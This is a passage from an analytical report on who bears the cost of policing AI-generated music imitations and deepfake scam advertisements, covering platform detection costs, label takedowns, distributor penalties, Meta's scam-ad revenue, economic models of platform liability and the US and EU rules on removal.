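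If the 90,000 AI-generated tracks that Deezer receives each day are around half of its uploads, its total is roughly 180,000 a day. At three minutes a track, that is 9,000 hours of audio. I assume that a human reviewer takes ten minutes per track to listen, look at the artist's profile and record a decision, and costs the platform $25 an hour including overheads.

| Task | Cost per track checked | Cost per day | Cost per year |
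|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every track in full at Modulate's price | $0.0035 | $630 | $230,000 |
| Scan every track in full at AI or Not's price | $0.90 | $162,000 | $59 million |
| Scan ten seconds of every track at AI or Not's price | $0.05 | $9,000 | $3.3 million |
| Have a person review 1% of tracks | $4.17 | $7,500 | $2.7 million |

A large platform would probably pay closer to the lower scanning price, because a classifier as small as the one Afchar and colleagues built takes little computing power to run, and a customer with 180,000 tracks a day can bargain. At that price, reviewing 1% of the tracks costs about 12 times as much as scanning all of them. The reviews would take 300 hours a day, or about 64 full-time jobs.

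The cost of review depends on how many legitimate tracks the software flags. If one upload in a thousand is an imitation, as assumed earlier, the same detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 178 imitations and 1,800 legitimate tracks a day. Reviewing them all would cost about $46 per imitation found. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lower that to about $8 and save the platform nearly $2.5 million a year, ten times the cheaper scanning bill. A platform that reviews its flags therefore has a financial reason to buy a more accurate detector. A platform that acts on flags automatically saves the reviewers' wages but shifts the cost to the musicians it wrongly flags.

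Checking music already in the catalogue costs extra. Deezer has 120 million songs, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Scanning them all once would cost about $420,000 at the low price and $108 million at the high one. A platform would have to scan its catalogue again whenever it wanted to use an improved detector to find fakes that the old one had missed.

The cost of developing a detector is harder to estimate, although a company can recover some of it by selling the tool. According to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*, Deezer began licensing its detector after successful tests with the French collecting society Sacem, but did not announce a price.

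Apple, too, says in *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation* that a person always reviews suspected manipulation before it takes anything down. The guide doesn't make clear how this fits with its statement that Apple "automatically" removes an AI-generated song when it finds that most of the song's plays are manipulated. Both statements can be true if a person confirms the manipulation first and the removal follows without a further decision.

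### What labels spend

Record labels search the services for fakes of their own artists and send removal requests. Sony Music had sent more than 75,000 by March 2025 and more than 135,000 a year later. Sony told the *Financial Times* that the total had passed 260,000 by October 2026 (Schwarzkopp 2026, *Sony Music will 260.000 KI-Fakes entfernen lassen*). The company sent about 165 requests a day in the year to March 2026 and about 620 a day over the next six and a half months.

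Imitators may be uploading more fakes, Sony may be searching harder, or the same files may be coming back. Sony told the *Financial Times* that it expects platforms to keep removed content from reappearing and that the work is increasingly arduous. If many of the returning files are identical, Sony is paying people for work that fingerprint matching could do almost for free. The platforms decide whether to grant Sony's removal requests.

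Under the same assumptions as for platform reviewers, Sony's 125,000 requests since March 2026 would have taken about 21,000 hours and cost about $520,000. That is a small sum for one of the three largest companies in an industry that earned $31.7 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal*. The same article reports that Sony believes it has found only a fraction of the fakes, so a thorough search would cost much more.

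A label probably loses more from slow takedowns than it spends on the paperwork. Dennis Kooker, who runs Sony Music's global digital business, calls deepfakes "demand-driven" and says in Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes* that the worst ones appear while an artist is promoting new music. A fake that stays up for two weeks around an album's release may get a large share of its lifetime plays in that time, so removing it in the third week would then recover little.

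### What distributors spend

Apple asks distributors in its guide to check for impersonation and to hire an outside auditor who specialises in fraud. In September 2026 IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, launched a Streaming Integrity Initiative with broader requirements. *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the initiative's members commit to verify uploaders' identities and rights, screen music before release, investigate suspicious jumps in plays, share information about banned uploaders where the law allows, and keep auditing their own systems.

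The three major label groups and distributors including CD Baby, Ditto Music and Symphonic signed. DistroKid, TuneCore and its parent Believe, UnitedMasters and TikTok's SoundOn did not, although some of them belong to an older group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance. DistroKid alone handles an estimated 30 to 40% of new music, so a fraudster rejected by the signatories can still turn to a large distributor. A distributor that checks passports also risks losing honest customers to one that doesn't.

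Screening need not cost much. DistroKid delivers about 35,000 tracks a day (Houghton, 2026, *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*). Scanning them for signs of AI at Modulate's price would cost about $45,000 a year. Identity checks, reviewers and appeals staff would cost far more.

Distributors also pay when fraud gets through. Apple introduced charges for stream manipulation in 2022, at 5 to 25% of the royalties the fake plays would have earned. In February 2026 it doubled them to 10 to 50%, and Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* reports that Apple gave the growth of AI-generated content as a main reason. 9to5Mac explains that an operator whose fake plays would have earned $1 million loses those royalties and can owe up to $500,000 more.

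Ross notes that the $17 million estimate for the 2 billion plays Apple excluded in 2025 comes from a royalty calculator made by the law firm Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, not from Apple. Charging for all of those plays under the new penalty scale would have brought in between $1.7 million and $8.5 million. Oliver Schusser of Apple Music says the penalties put money back into the system for people who don't cheat.

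Since April 2024, Spotify has charged labels and distributors a flat €10 a month for each track with flagrant artificial streaming. The charge applies when more than 90% of a track's plays are fake, according to Hypebot's *Spotify to charge $10 per song for fake streams*. That article relied on several unnamed sources and was written before the rule took effect.

An unknown musician crosses a percentage threshold far more easily than a star does. Suppose a play is worth one cent, and bots play tracks by both a little-known musician and Ana, the singer with a million plays a month.

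| | Little-known musician | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine plays in the month | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Bot plays | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Fake share of plays | 91% | 9% |
| Royalties from genuine plays | $2 | $10,000 |
| Charge at 10 to 50% of the fake plays' royalties | $2 to $10 | $100 to $500 |
| Charge at €10 above 90% fake | €10 | None |

Spotify's charge would apply to Ana's track only after more than 9 million bot plays, but to the little-known musician's track after about 1,800, which a single bot-run playlist could supply. Apple's percentage scale is more proportionate because it grows with the money at stake, but Apple has not explained where on the scale a small case falls or whether it ignores the smallest ones.

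### What artists spend

Artists mostly pay in time. They enrol in likeness detection where they can, look for fakes, report them and wait.

An artist signed to Sony has a company searching for imitations on her behalf, and a manager or agent can review her likeness matches. Owen Lyman-Schmidt of the Philadelphia folk duo Makeshift Hammer, who works as a private detective to support his music, had neither. He found out that someone was using the duo's recordings when a longtime listener sent a message about a Spotify album by an unknown act, Carey Dupont. The album contained the duo's recordings, slightly sped up or slowed down, with altered titles such as "Bankers and Liars" for "Banker and a Liar". Lyman-Schmidt says it was on every streaming service.

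These were altered copies of recordings, not AI imitations of a voice, but an unsigned singer looking for clones of her voice has the same problem, because neither the uploader's name nor the album title identifies her.

An unsigned musician who spends ten minutes a week searching each of five services for imitations spends about 43 hours a year, worth roughly $1,100 at $25 an hour. If she gets 20,000 plays a month at one cent each, she earns $2,400 a year from streaming, so the time she spends searching is worth nearly half that income. A star who earns $1 million a year from streaming could pay someone to do the same search for about 0.1% of that income.

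The reward for finding a fake is just as uneven. If a clone takes a tenth of the unsigned musician's plays, she loses $20 a month. Spending three hours reporting it and following up would cost her $75 of time, so the effort would pay for itself only if the clone would otherwise have stayed up for nearly four more months. A musician who cares about her name may do it anyway, as Murphy Campbell did, but one who looks only at the money would often be right to ignore the fake.

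### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers often argue that the cost of a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, whom they call the cheapest cost avoider. The US legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in his work on accidents. The argument is about incentives as well as fairness, because people take precautions against losses they will have to pay for. Putting the loss on the party with the cheapest precaution therefore prevents the harm at the lowest total cost.

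Suppose a fake will cost an artist $100. She could find it in time by spending $60 on searching, and the platform could do so by spending $2 on scanning. If she bears the loss, she spends $60 to avoid it, $58 more than necessary. If her search would cost $120, she doesn't search and loses the $100, although $2 of scanning would have prevented the loss. If the platform bears the loss, it spends the $2 in both cases.

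Which party can police imitations most cheaply depends on the step. The distributor is best placed to find out who uploaded a track, because it opened the account and sends the money. If it also screens tracks before delivery, one decision replaces a separate removal on each service. The streaming service is best placed to spot bots, because only it can see which accounts played a track and when. It can also search all its uploads for a voice at once, whereas artists searching on their own would each have to go through the same catalogue.

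The artist or her representative can most easily confirm whether she gave permission, so it makes sense for the platform to search for imitations and the artist to decide which ones to allow. YouTube's new search for copies of participating artists' singing voices closely follows this division, as does Spotify's trial of profile approval for releases under an artist's name.

Elsewhere, artists and labels still do much of the searching. Sony's 260,000 requests are the clearest sign, because its staff are searching services whose owners could search their own files more cheaply. Victoria Oakley, the head of IFPI, wants services to detect AI-generated or fake music when it arrives, and says "it's very simple to fix". She is right that scanning is cheap, but finding a clone of Adele among 90,000 AI-generated tracks requires a voice match, and somebody has to supply a sample of every voice. A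 label can easily supply samples for its whole roster, which would be a much better use of its staff than sending the same notice several times.

### When distributors pass the charge on

Charging distributors for fake plays only partly fits the principle. A distributor can't see the bots, but it can refuse an anonymous uploader or close a repeat offender's account. Apple's daily reports of flagged plays give distributors some of the information they lack.

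However, distributors often pass the charge on to their customers. TuneCore tells customers that it will take Spotify's fee from their account balance or the payment method on file. EmuBands, another distributor, says in *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* that its terms also pass the fine on to the customer. It also reports fines caused by playlists that used bots without the knowledge of the genuine artists on them.

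Passing on the charge makes sense when the customer bought the bot plays, and it may teach others to avoid companies that sell guaranteed plays. It does no good when the customer had no part in the fraud. The charge then falls on the person least able to prevent the harm, since an artist can't stop a stranger from adding her song to a playlist.

The system also collects charges more reliably from honest musicians than from fraudsters. An honest musician has a working bank card, a balance and a catalogue that she doesn't want to lose, while a fraudster can empty the account and open another under a new name. The distributor then has to pay the charge itself, which gives it a reason to verify identities or hold back the first few months of a new account's royalties. But it can recover the other charges from its honest customers, so it has little incentive to defend them.

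Distributors could spread the charges they can't trace to a guilty customer among all their customers. If a distributor with 100,000 customers received 1,000 such charges in a month, the €10,000 bill would come to 10 cents each. Honest artists would still pay, but the amount would be small and predictable, much like an insurance premium. But musicians who buy dubious promotion would pay no more than anyone else, so the distributor would still have to charge customers individually where it had evidence against them. Spotify could help by charging distributors according to their overall rate of fake plays, which they can influence, instead of track by track.

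Distributors' legal risk can also affect small artists. Universal's lawsuit exposes DistroKid to damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. In the weeks after Universal sued, independent musicians reported that their songs had disappeared without warning, including original recordings, covers they were paying to license, and music out of copyright. Houghton reports that the musician McGwire said DistroKid had removed six of his songs, one of them for allegedly sampling a song that came out two years after his own. DistroKid says it removed "a very small number of recordings" because of Universal's claims and regrets the disruption.

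The earlier threshold for removal, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), shows why a distributor might remove too much, because a distributor counts only its own costs. If a wrong removal loses it a customer who pays $25 a year, and a missed infringement costs it the full $150,000, it should remove any song with more than about one chance in 6,000 of infringing. Most infringements never reach court, however. If only one in a thousand costs that much, the average miss costs $150 and the threshold rises to about 14%. Six out of seven removals of songs right at that threshold would be mistakes. If the distributor also had to compensate the musician $500 for lost income and wasted promotion, the threshold would rise to about 78%.

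A rule that makes distributors pay for the fakes they let through should also hold them responsible for the legitimate music they block. Otherwise they will block too much, which costs musicians income. The rule could require a fixed payment for each wrongful removal, or set a deadline for the distributor to restore the song or explain its decision. Either would raise fees somewhat, so a distributor that competes on price is unlikely to adopt it on its own.

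The companies that make the generators pay almost none of the cost of policing, except those facing lawsuits over training data. In an IFPI study that Houghton cites, 90.4% of the AI-generated tracks reviewed came from Suno and 75.8% reached services through DistroKid. IFPI represents the labels in dispute with both companies, and the percentages depend on which tracks it chose to review. If the percentages are roughly right, Suno could do some of the work more cheaply than anyone else, by marking its output and comparing generated vocals with the voices of singers who have asked for protection. Suno could not do this for open-source generators, which people can run on their own computers with the checks removed.

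## When does policing imitation pay for the platform?

Scanning uploads is cheap, so how hard a platform looks for imitations depends mostly on what it gains or loses by finding one. Some platforms earn money when they find an imitation, while others lose a paying customer.

### A simple model

Suppose a platform decides what share *q* of the imitations on its service to catch. Each imitation it removes spares it a loss *L*, made up of departing users, pressure from rights holders and fines. It gives up the revenue *R* that the imitation would have brought in. It also removes *w* legitimate items by mistake, and each of those costs it *K* in lost revenue and angry uploaders. The platform's gain from one removal is

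*G* = *L* − *R* − *w* × *K*

The platform keeps searching until finding the next imitation would cost more than *G*, its gain from catching one. If *G* is negative, it doesn't search at all. Suppose that catching a share *q* of imitations costs 5*q*² dollars per imitation uploaded, so that catching half costs $1.25 and catching 90% costs $4.05. The platform then does best by catching a share *q* = *G*/10.

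*G* leaves out other people's losses. Suppose each imitation left online costs the platform $2, earns it $1 of revenue, and costs outsiders, such as the singer or a defrauded viewer, $8. For every two imitations it removes, the platform also removes one legitimate item by mistake, which costs the platform $1 and the item's maker $5. The platform gains only $0.50 from each imitation removed, so it catches 5% of them. Counting everyone's losses, each removal prevents $10 of harm and causes $3 of losses from mistakes, so the best share to catch is 70%. The $1 of revenue is excluded from this calculation because it only moves money from one party to another.

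| What the platform has to pay for | Its gain per removal | Share caught | Net benefit to everyone, per imitation uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own losses | $0.50 | 5% | $0.34 |
| Also outsiders' harm from imitations it misses | $8.50 | 85% | $2.34 |
| Also makers' losses from wrongful removals | $6.00 | 60% | $2.40 |
| Also gives up its revenue from imitations it misses | $7.00 | 70% | $2.45 |

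A platform that pays for misses but not for wrongful removals catches too much. In this example the excess does little damage overall, but it raises the loss to makers of legitimate items from about $0.13 to $2.13 per imitation uploaded. If a wrongful removal costs the maker $15, the best share to catch falls to 20%, but a platform liable only for misses still catches 85%. Everyone together is then $1.91 worse off per imitation than if the platform had done nothing. Anyone who wants to make platforms pay only for misses therefore needs to know what a wrongful removal costs, which almost nobody has measured.

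### Content ID earns money from copies

When a label claims a video through Content ID and runs advertisements on it, the copy earns money for both the label and YouTube. In the model, enforcement then increases the platform's revenue. By December 2024 YouTube had paid rights holders $12 billion this way, according to Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation*. Rights holders had monetised more than 90% of that year's claims. If YouTube kept the same 45% of advertising revenue that it keeps from ordinary videos, it earned about $9.8 billion from these claims.

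YouTube also needs the labels' goodwill. *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, published with YouTube's first report on copyright claims, puts the company's payments to the music industry since March 2020 at more than $4 billion. Over 30% of that, or at least $1.2 billion, came from videos uploaded by users. EFF argues that YouTube has strong reasons to show large studios and labels that it polices copying, and that creators' right to reuse material suffers as a result. Both its income and pressure from labels push YouTube towards more claims.

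Wrong claims cost YouTube very little. If a video earns $10 from advertising, YouTube keeps $4.50 whether the other $5.50 goes to the uploader or to a false claimant. It loses money only if the claimant blocks the video or the creator stops making videos. This, along with the difficulty of knowing who owns a song, may help explain why YouTube leaves most disputes to the two sides.

The same incentive doesn't yet extend to cloned voices. Because singers can't collect the advertising revenue from clones, each removal costs YouTube its share. If singers could collect it, YouTube would have a financial reason to search thoroughly. But people would also try to enrol voices that aren't theirs, just as people have claimed recordings they don't own, so YouTube would need to verify singers before paying them.

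### Subscription services lose little from fake plays

Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide. Under the pro rata system, every 1% of plays from bots would have moved about $100 million from artists to fraudsters, while Spotify's own share of subscription income would have stayed the same. A bot on a paid account even brings in a subscription fee.

A clone that draws listeners away from the real singer doesn't cost the service money, because subscribers pay the same fee whichever version they play. The service loses money only if imitations annoy people enough to cancel, and so few people play AI-generated music that most subscribers have probably never noticed an imitation.

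Streaming services spend money on detection mainly because they can't operate without the large labels' catalogues. Labels whose artists lose royalties to imitations can demand better policing when they renew their licences. Services with free accounts also have advertisers to consider, who may spend less if they are paying for bots to hear their advertisements.

These pressures protect some artists better than others. A service would lose millions of subscribers if a major label withdrew its music over fakes, but almost none if an unsigned folk singer did. A service that weighs only its own losses will therefore respond to the label first, even when the singer has lost a larger share of her income. Charging distributors for fake plays changes the calculation somewhat, because the service no longer bears the whole cost of enforcement.

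### Meta and celebrity scam advertisements

An imitator who runs a deepfake advertisement is the platform's customer. In 2025, scammers used Instagram advertisements with AI-generated videos of the Goldman Sachs strategist Abby Joseph Cohen to draw investors into fraudulent WhatsApp groups (Fortune, 2025). Meta owns both services and sold the advertising space.

Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters show in unusual detail how a platform weighs income from scam advertisements. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles from November and December 2025. Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.28 per thousand showings.

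None of these figures is specific to deepfakes. The closest is the $3.5 billion Meta earns every six months from scam advertisements that "present higher legal risk", a group that includes those impersonating a brand or public figure. The figures also overstate what Meta would lose by banning the advertisers. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so when a scammer drops out, the next bidder takes the slot and Meta loses only the difference between the two prices.

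#### How Meta chose whom to ban

Meta banned an advertiser automatically only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. By the removal threshold worked out earlier, that cut-off suits a company that considers banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. If the software's scores were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers scored at 90% would be fraudsters, and Meta would not automatically ban any of them. A ratio of 19 to 1 seems hard to justify when one scam can take someone's savings, even though honest small businesses need protection from mistaken bans.

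Meta charged suspected scammers below the cut-off higher prices, which it called "penalty bids". Suppose a platform sells 100 scam advertisements at $10 each, then raises the price to $15, and 40 of the buyers leave. Users see 40% fewer scams, but revenue falls only from $1,000 to $900. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, which suggests the policy deterred some fraud. Meta also earned more from each scammer who stayed.

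According to the documents, the enforcement team also could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion from the higher-risk group over six months, and the limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

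Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, or about 18 cents per thousand showings when spread over a year's high-risk scam advertisements. A thousand showings brought in $1.28, so *L* was smaller than *R* in the model. One document from November 2024 concluded that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

Public figures got somewhat more attention than ordinary victims. In 2022 Meta directed staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities and major brands, because such scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. But in April 2025 staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

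#### What happened when Meta tried harder

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that how much it caught depended more on its spending on enforcement than on its technology. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their work against scams worldwide.

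Meta could also have verified the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue, for a total of up to about $9.9 billion. In another internal analysis, Meta estimated that European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Because the two totals are close, liability in those markets alone might have made worldwide verification worth its cost.

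Meta faced a much larger penalty in Taiwan, where regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. That is about as much as Meta earned from showing high-risk advertisements 140 million times. Meta rushed to verify advertisers after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that advertisements impersonating people's identities fell by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by at most 29%. The ministry's figure covers a longer period and reflects other measures, including the ministry's AI scanner, so verification alone probably achieved less than 94%.

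Meta recovered much of the lost revenue because its system showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead. Staff recognised that this moved the harm to those countries. A penalty in one country may therefore do less good worldwide than it appears to, although it still protects people there.

Platforms can also reduce the chance of a fine without removing all the scams. In Japan, Meta found out which celebrity names and other terms people searched for in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent results. It later did this in other countries. Stone said the practice was not misleading, since the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. He is right about those ads, but a regulator who judged the platform by the same searches would overestimate the improvement.

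#### Meta's reply, face recognition and later cases

Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but didn't give it. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 and that user reports of them had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents also include targets for cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The drop in reports is some evidence of progress, but people may also stop reporting when nothing happens. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

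Meta also uses face recognition. In October 2024 it announced a test in which software compares the face in a suspected scam advertisement with the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and the advertisement is a scam, Meta blocks it. A match is stronger evidence here than on YouTube, because Meta already suspects the advertisement. But the check covers only advertisements that Meta's other software has flagged, so it can't catch scams that the other software misses. Singapore plans to broaden its requirements, which include face recognition to prevent the impersonation of public figures.

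The problem persisted into 2026. In October, the investor Mark Cuban complained that AI deepfakes of him were promoting fake diabetes treatments on Facebook (Puri, 2026, *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Allowing AI Deepfake Scams*). A month earlier, three users who say they lost money to scammers sued Meta over cryptocurrency advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*).

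Meta has also sold advertising to people who sell imitation tools. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Mantzarlis (2026) audited ads for apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Many of the ads came from a network of repeat advertisers that he considers easy to identify. If he is right, better deepfake detection would have made little difference, since Meta could have recognised the advertisers without it.

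### Economic models of platform liability

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, study when it helps to make a platform pay for harm that its users or advertisers cause. In their model, the platform charges firms for each contact with a user. Some firms are harmless, while others gain more from each contact but cause more harm than they gain. The platform can deter the harmful firms by raising its price, or pay to detect and block them.

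An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. An honest advertiser gains $4 from each contact and harms nobody. A fraudster gains $6 and has a 50% chance of costing the user $20, an expected loss of $10. One advertiser in five is a fraudster. The platform charges $4 per contact, the most an honest advertiser will pay, and fraudsters pay it too because they still keep $2.

If victims can't recover anything, each fraudster earns the platform $4, so it spends nothing on detection. Making the platform pay $8 per victim still gives it no reason to look for fraudsters, because its expected payment of $4 per fraudster only cancels that income. Above $8, the platform loses money on each fraudster and starts to look for them.

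Hua and Spier find that the best payment can be less than the full harm. Here it is $16. The platform then expects to pay $8 and loses $4 on each fraudster, which is also society's loss, the $10 of harm less the fraudster's $6 gain. At $20 the platform would lose $6 and search too hard. This calculation counts the fraudster's gain as a benefit to society. For a legislator who gives no weight to the $2 the fraudster keeps, full liability of $20 would be right.

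Platform liability is unnecessary if fraudsters can pay victims enough. If victims could recover $6 each, a fraudster's expected gain would drop to $3, below the honest advertiser's $4. The platform would earn $16 by charging the four honest advertisers $4 each and $15 by charging all five advertisers $3, so it would keep the $4 price and the fraudster would leave. Scammers who hide behind false names and move money abroad rarely pay anything, so the case for holding the platform liable is stronger for scam advertisements than for a label's licensed remix.

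Hua and Spier leave out the possibility of charging detected bad firms higher prices, noting that this would give a platform more reason to keep them. In the example, a platform that charged identified fraudsters their full $6 would keep them unless it had to pay more than $12 per victim. Meta's penalty bids work in a similar way, so a law that allows such pricing would need heavier penalties for the harm that remains.

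Their conclusions change with several assumptions:

- If users choose each transaction, understand its risks and can see how carefully the platform checks sellers, a risky platform loses business and liability is unnecessary. People scrolling past a fake Mark Cuban are in a poor position to do any of this.
- Fierce competition between platforms can lead them to police too much, so the best level of liability may be lower than for a monopoly.
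- If the platform sometimes blocks honest firms, the best level of liability is the same or higher.

The last result seems to contradict the danger of over-removal, but it follows from the pricing. When honest firms are the ones least willing to pay, the platform charges them everything they gain from a contact. The platform then bears the whole loss when it blocks an honest firm by mistake, so it is already careful. However, a musician whose song is wrongly removed from YouTube or Spotify loses money and reputation that the platform never received. The case for making distributors pay for wrongful removals of such uploaders' work therefore applies to platforms too.

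#### Copyright filters and false notices

De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, study a platform closer to YouTube, which earns advertising money and can build a filter to block infringing uploads. A stricter filter also blocks more original uploads. A rights holder finds some of the copies that get through and sends notices. With no liability, the platform builds no filter, since every blocked upload reduces its views. A safe harbour, which protects the platform whenever it removes an item after a notice, gives it a reason to build only a weak filter, because the platform saves the cost of handling notices but ignores the harm from copies nobody finds.

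To correct this, De Chiara and colleagues propose a payment to the state for each upheld notice. Their formula can be rearranged as

*d* = [(1 − *η*) × (*H* − *S*) − *γ* × *S* × *β* / (1 − *β*)] / *η*

Here *H* is the harm from a copy, *η* is the chance that the rights holder finds it, *S* is the combined benefit to viewers and uploaders of having an item online, and *β* is the share of uploads that are original. The filter wrongly blocks originals at *γ* times the rate at which it catches copies. With a harm of $100, a 50% chance of discovery, a combined benefit of $10, 80% original uploads and *γ* = 0.1, the payment is $82. If *γ* rises to 0.5, the payment drops to $50, because a filter that wrongly blocks more originals should be less strict.

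The payment rises steeply when victims have trouble finding copies. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 10%, the same formula gives $770. An unsigned singer may well miss nine clones in ten, so a penalty that depends on her notices would have to be many times the harm each clone does. A regulator could avoid such large penalties by testing the platform's search directly. To use the formula, the regulator would need to know the chance of discovery, and De Chiara and colleagues accept that their scheme requires a great deal of information.

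De Chiara and colleagues' other main result is that a platform will accept every notice, including wrong ones, if losing a dispute costs it a lot and winning brings it little. Rights holders then have no reason to check their notices. They therefore propose that a rights holder pay a penalty when a court rejects its notice. In their numerical example, if a rights holder who wins is awarded the full harm of 1,000, one who loses should pay 670.5. With no penalty, the award should be only 11.8. These amounts depend on the values they chose, but the award and the penalty have to rise together.

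False notices are common enough to matter. In 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form to be likely false claims of ownership. The model also covers a problem created by Content ID. Rights holders who can take an item's revenue claim every copy they find, including those that do them almost no harm, and the platform has to process all the claims.

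In one simulation, De Chiara and colleagues estimate that their basic scheme would raise total welfare by 38%, but only rights holders would gain, while the platform, viewers and uploaders would all be worse off. The simulation assumes that notices are accurate and that viewers don't care whether an item is original. If viewers prefer originals, a platform may build a filter even without liability. De Chiara, Manna and colleagues add in *The Economics of Online Copyright*, a summary for a general audience, that a platform renting its filter from another company needs stronger incentives, because the supplier may not share the platform's aims.

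#### Effects on the people who make things

A platform that has to police its sellers may pass the cost on to them. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models a marketplace where products that copy someone's intellectual property compete with the originals. In the model, liability can raise or lower the commission the platform charges, and can encourage or discourage innovation. According to the abstract of the 2022 version, liability tends to help innovation and consumers when innovators respond strongly to conditions on the platform and buyers don't, and tends to do harm in the opposite case.

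For music, this suggests that liability would help most if imitations were driving musicians to stop releasing songs and listeners would stay after the imitations were removed. It would help least if musicians kept releasing songs regardless and listeners left once the imitations were gone. AI-generated tracks get few listens, so a mass departure of listeners is unlikely, but there is little evidence on how many musicians have stopped releasing songs. The model also concerns a marketplace that takes a commission on each sale, so it fits Bandcamp's album sales better than Spotify's subscriptions.

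Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, models sellers who can make their products safer. The platform doesn't accept liability voluntarily, because sharing it would weaken sellers' efforts. Compulsory liability is more likely to help consumers when the platform faces competition, and less likely when sellers can't pay for the harm they cause. This seems to conflict with Hua and Spier, whose strongest case for liability involves firms that can't pay. Much of the difference comes from what the platform can do about such sellers. When Zennyo's platform can invest in screening them, liability encourages that investment and the gains are larger.

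Zennyo also warns that rules aimed only at established platforms may deter new ones from entering. A small music service could rent a detector for a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but it couldn't easily match Meta's legal resources or survive one large penalty. Setting payments in proportion to the harm on each service, rather than at the same fixed sum for every platform, would reduce that risk.

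## What does the law require of platforms?

Few laws require a platform to look for AI imitations. Most require it to act once somebody complains, and they differ over who may complain, how fast the platform must respond and what an uploader can do about a wrongful removal. In the United States, copyright law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on intimate images and Tennessee's ELVIS Act are in force. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice and appearance. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all illegal content, and the AI Act requires labels on some AI-made material. Denmark's government has proposed giving people a right over imitations of their own face and voice.

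| Rule | Who has to find the item | Who can complain | How fast the platform must act | After a wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law | Copyright owner | Owner or agent | "Expeditiously" | Platform normally restores it 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notification, unless the owner sues |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Person shown; platform looks for known identical copies | Person shown or a representative | 48 hours | No appeal in the Act |
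| ELVIS Act | Person imitated or their label | The same, by suing | No deadline | No procedure |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Person imitated; platform looks for re-uploads | Person imitated, heirs, licensees or label | As soon as feasible | Platform may restore it, 14 days or more after a notarised counter-notification |
| DSA | Whoever notices it | Anyone | In a "timely" manner | Reasons, a free appeal and an outside dispute body |
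| EU AI Act | Nobody | No removal procedure | No removal duty | Not applicable |
| Danish proposal | Person imitated | Person imitated | As under the DSA | As under the DSA |

### Why copyright rarely covers a cloned voice

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform is not liable for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice from the copyright owner. It doesn't have to search for copies to keep this protection. A sender who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement owes damages, but it is hard to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. In Lenz v. Universal Music, a dispute over a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. It also held that a sender who honestly believes the use is not fair is not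 liable, even if a court would later disagree.

Copyright protects a song and a recording of it, but not the sound of the singer's voice. US law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an existing one. A clone of Ana singing a new song therefore usually copies nothing that she or her label owns. If it sings one of her hits, it copies the song, but US streaming services have a compulsory licence for cover versions, so the songwriter gets paid and generally can't refuse. The licence doesn't cover videos, so a music publisher can still object to them.

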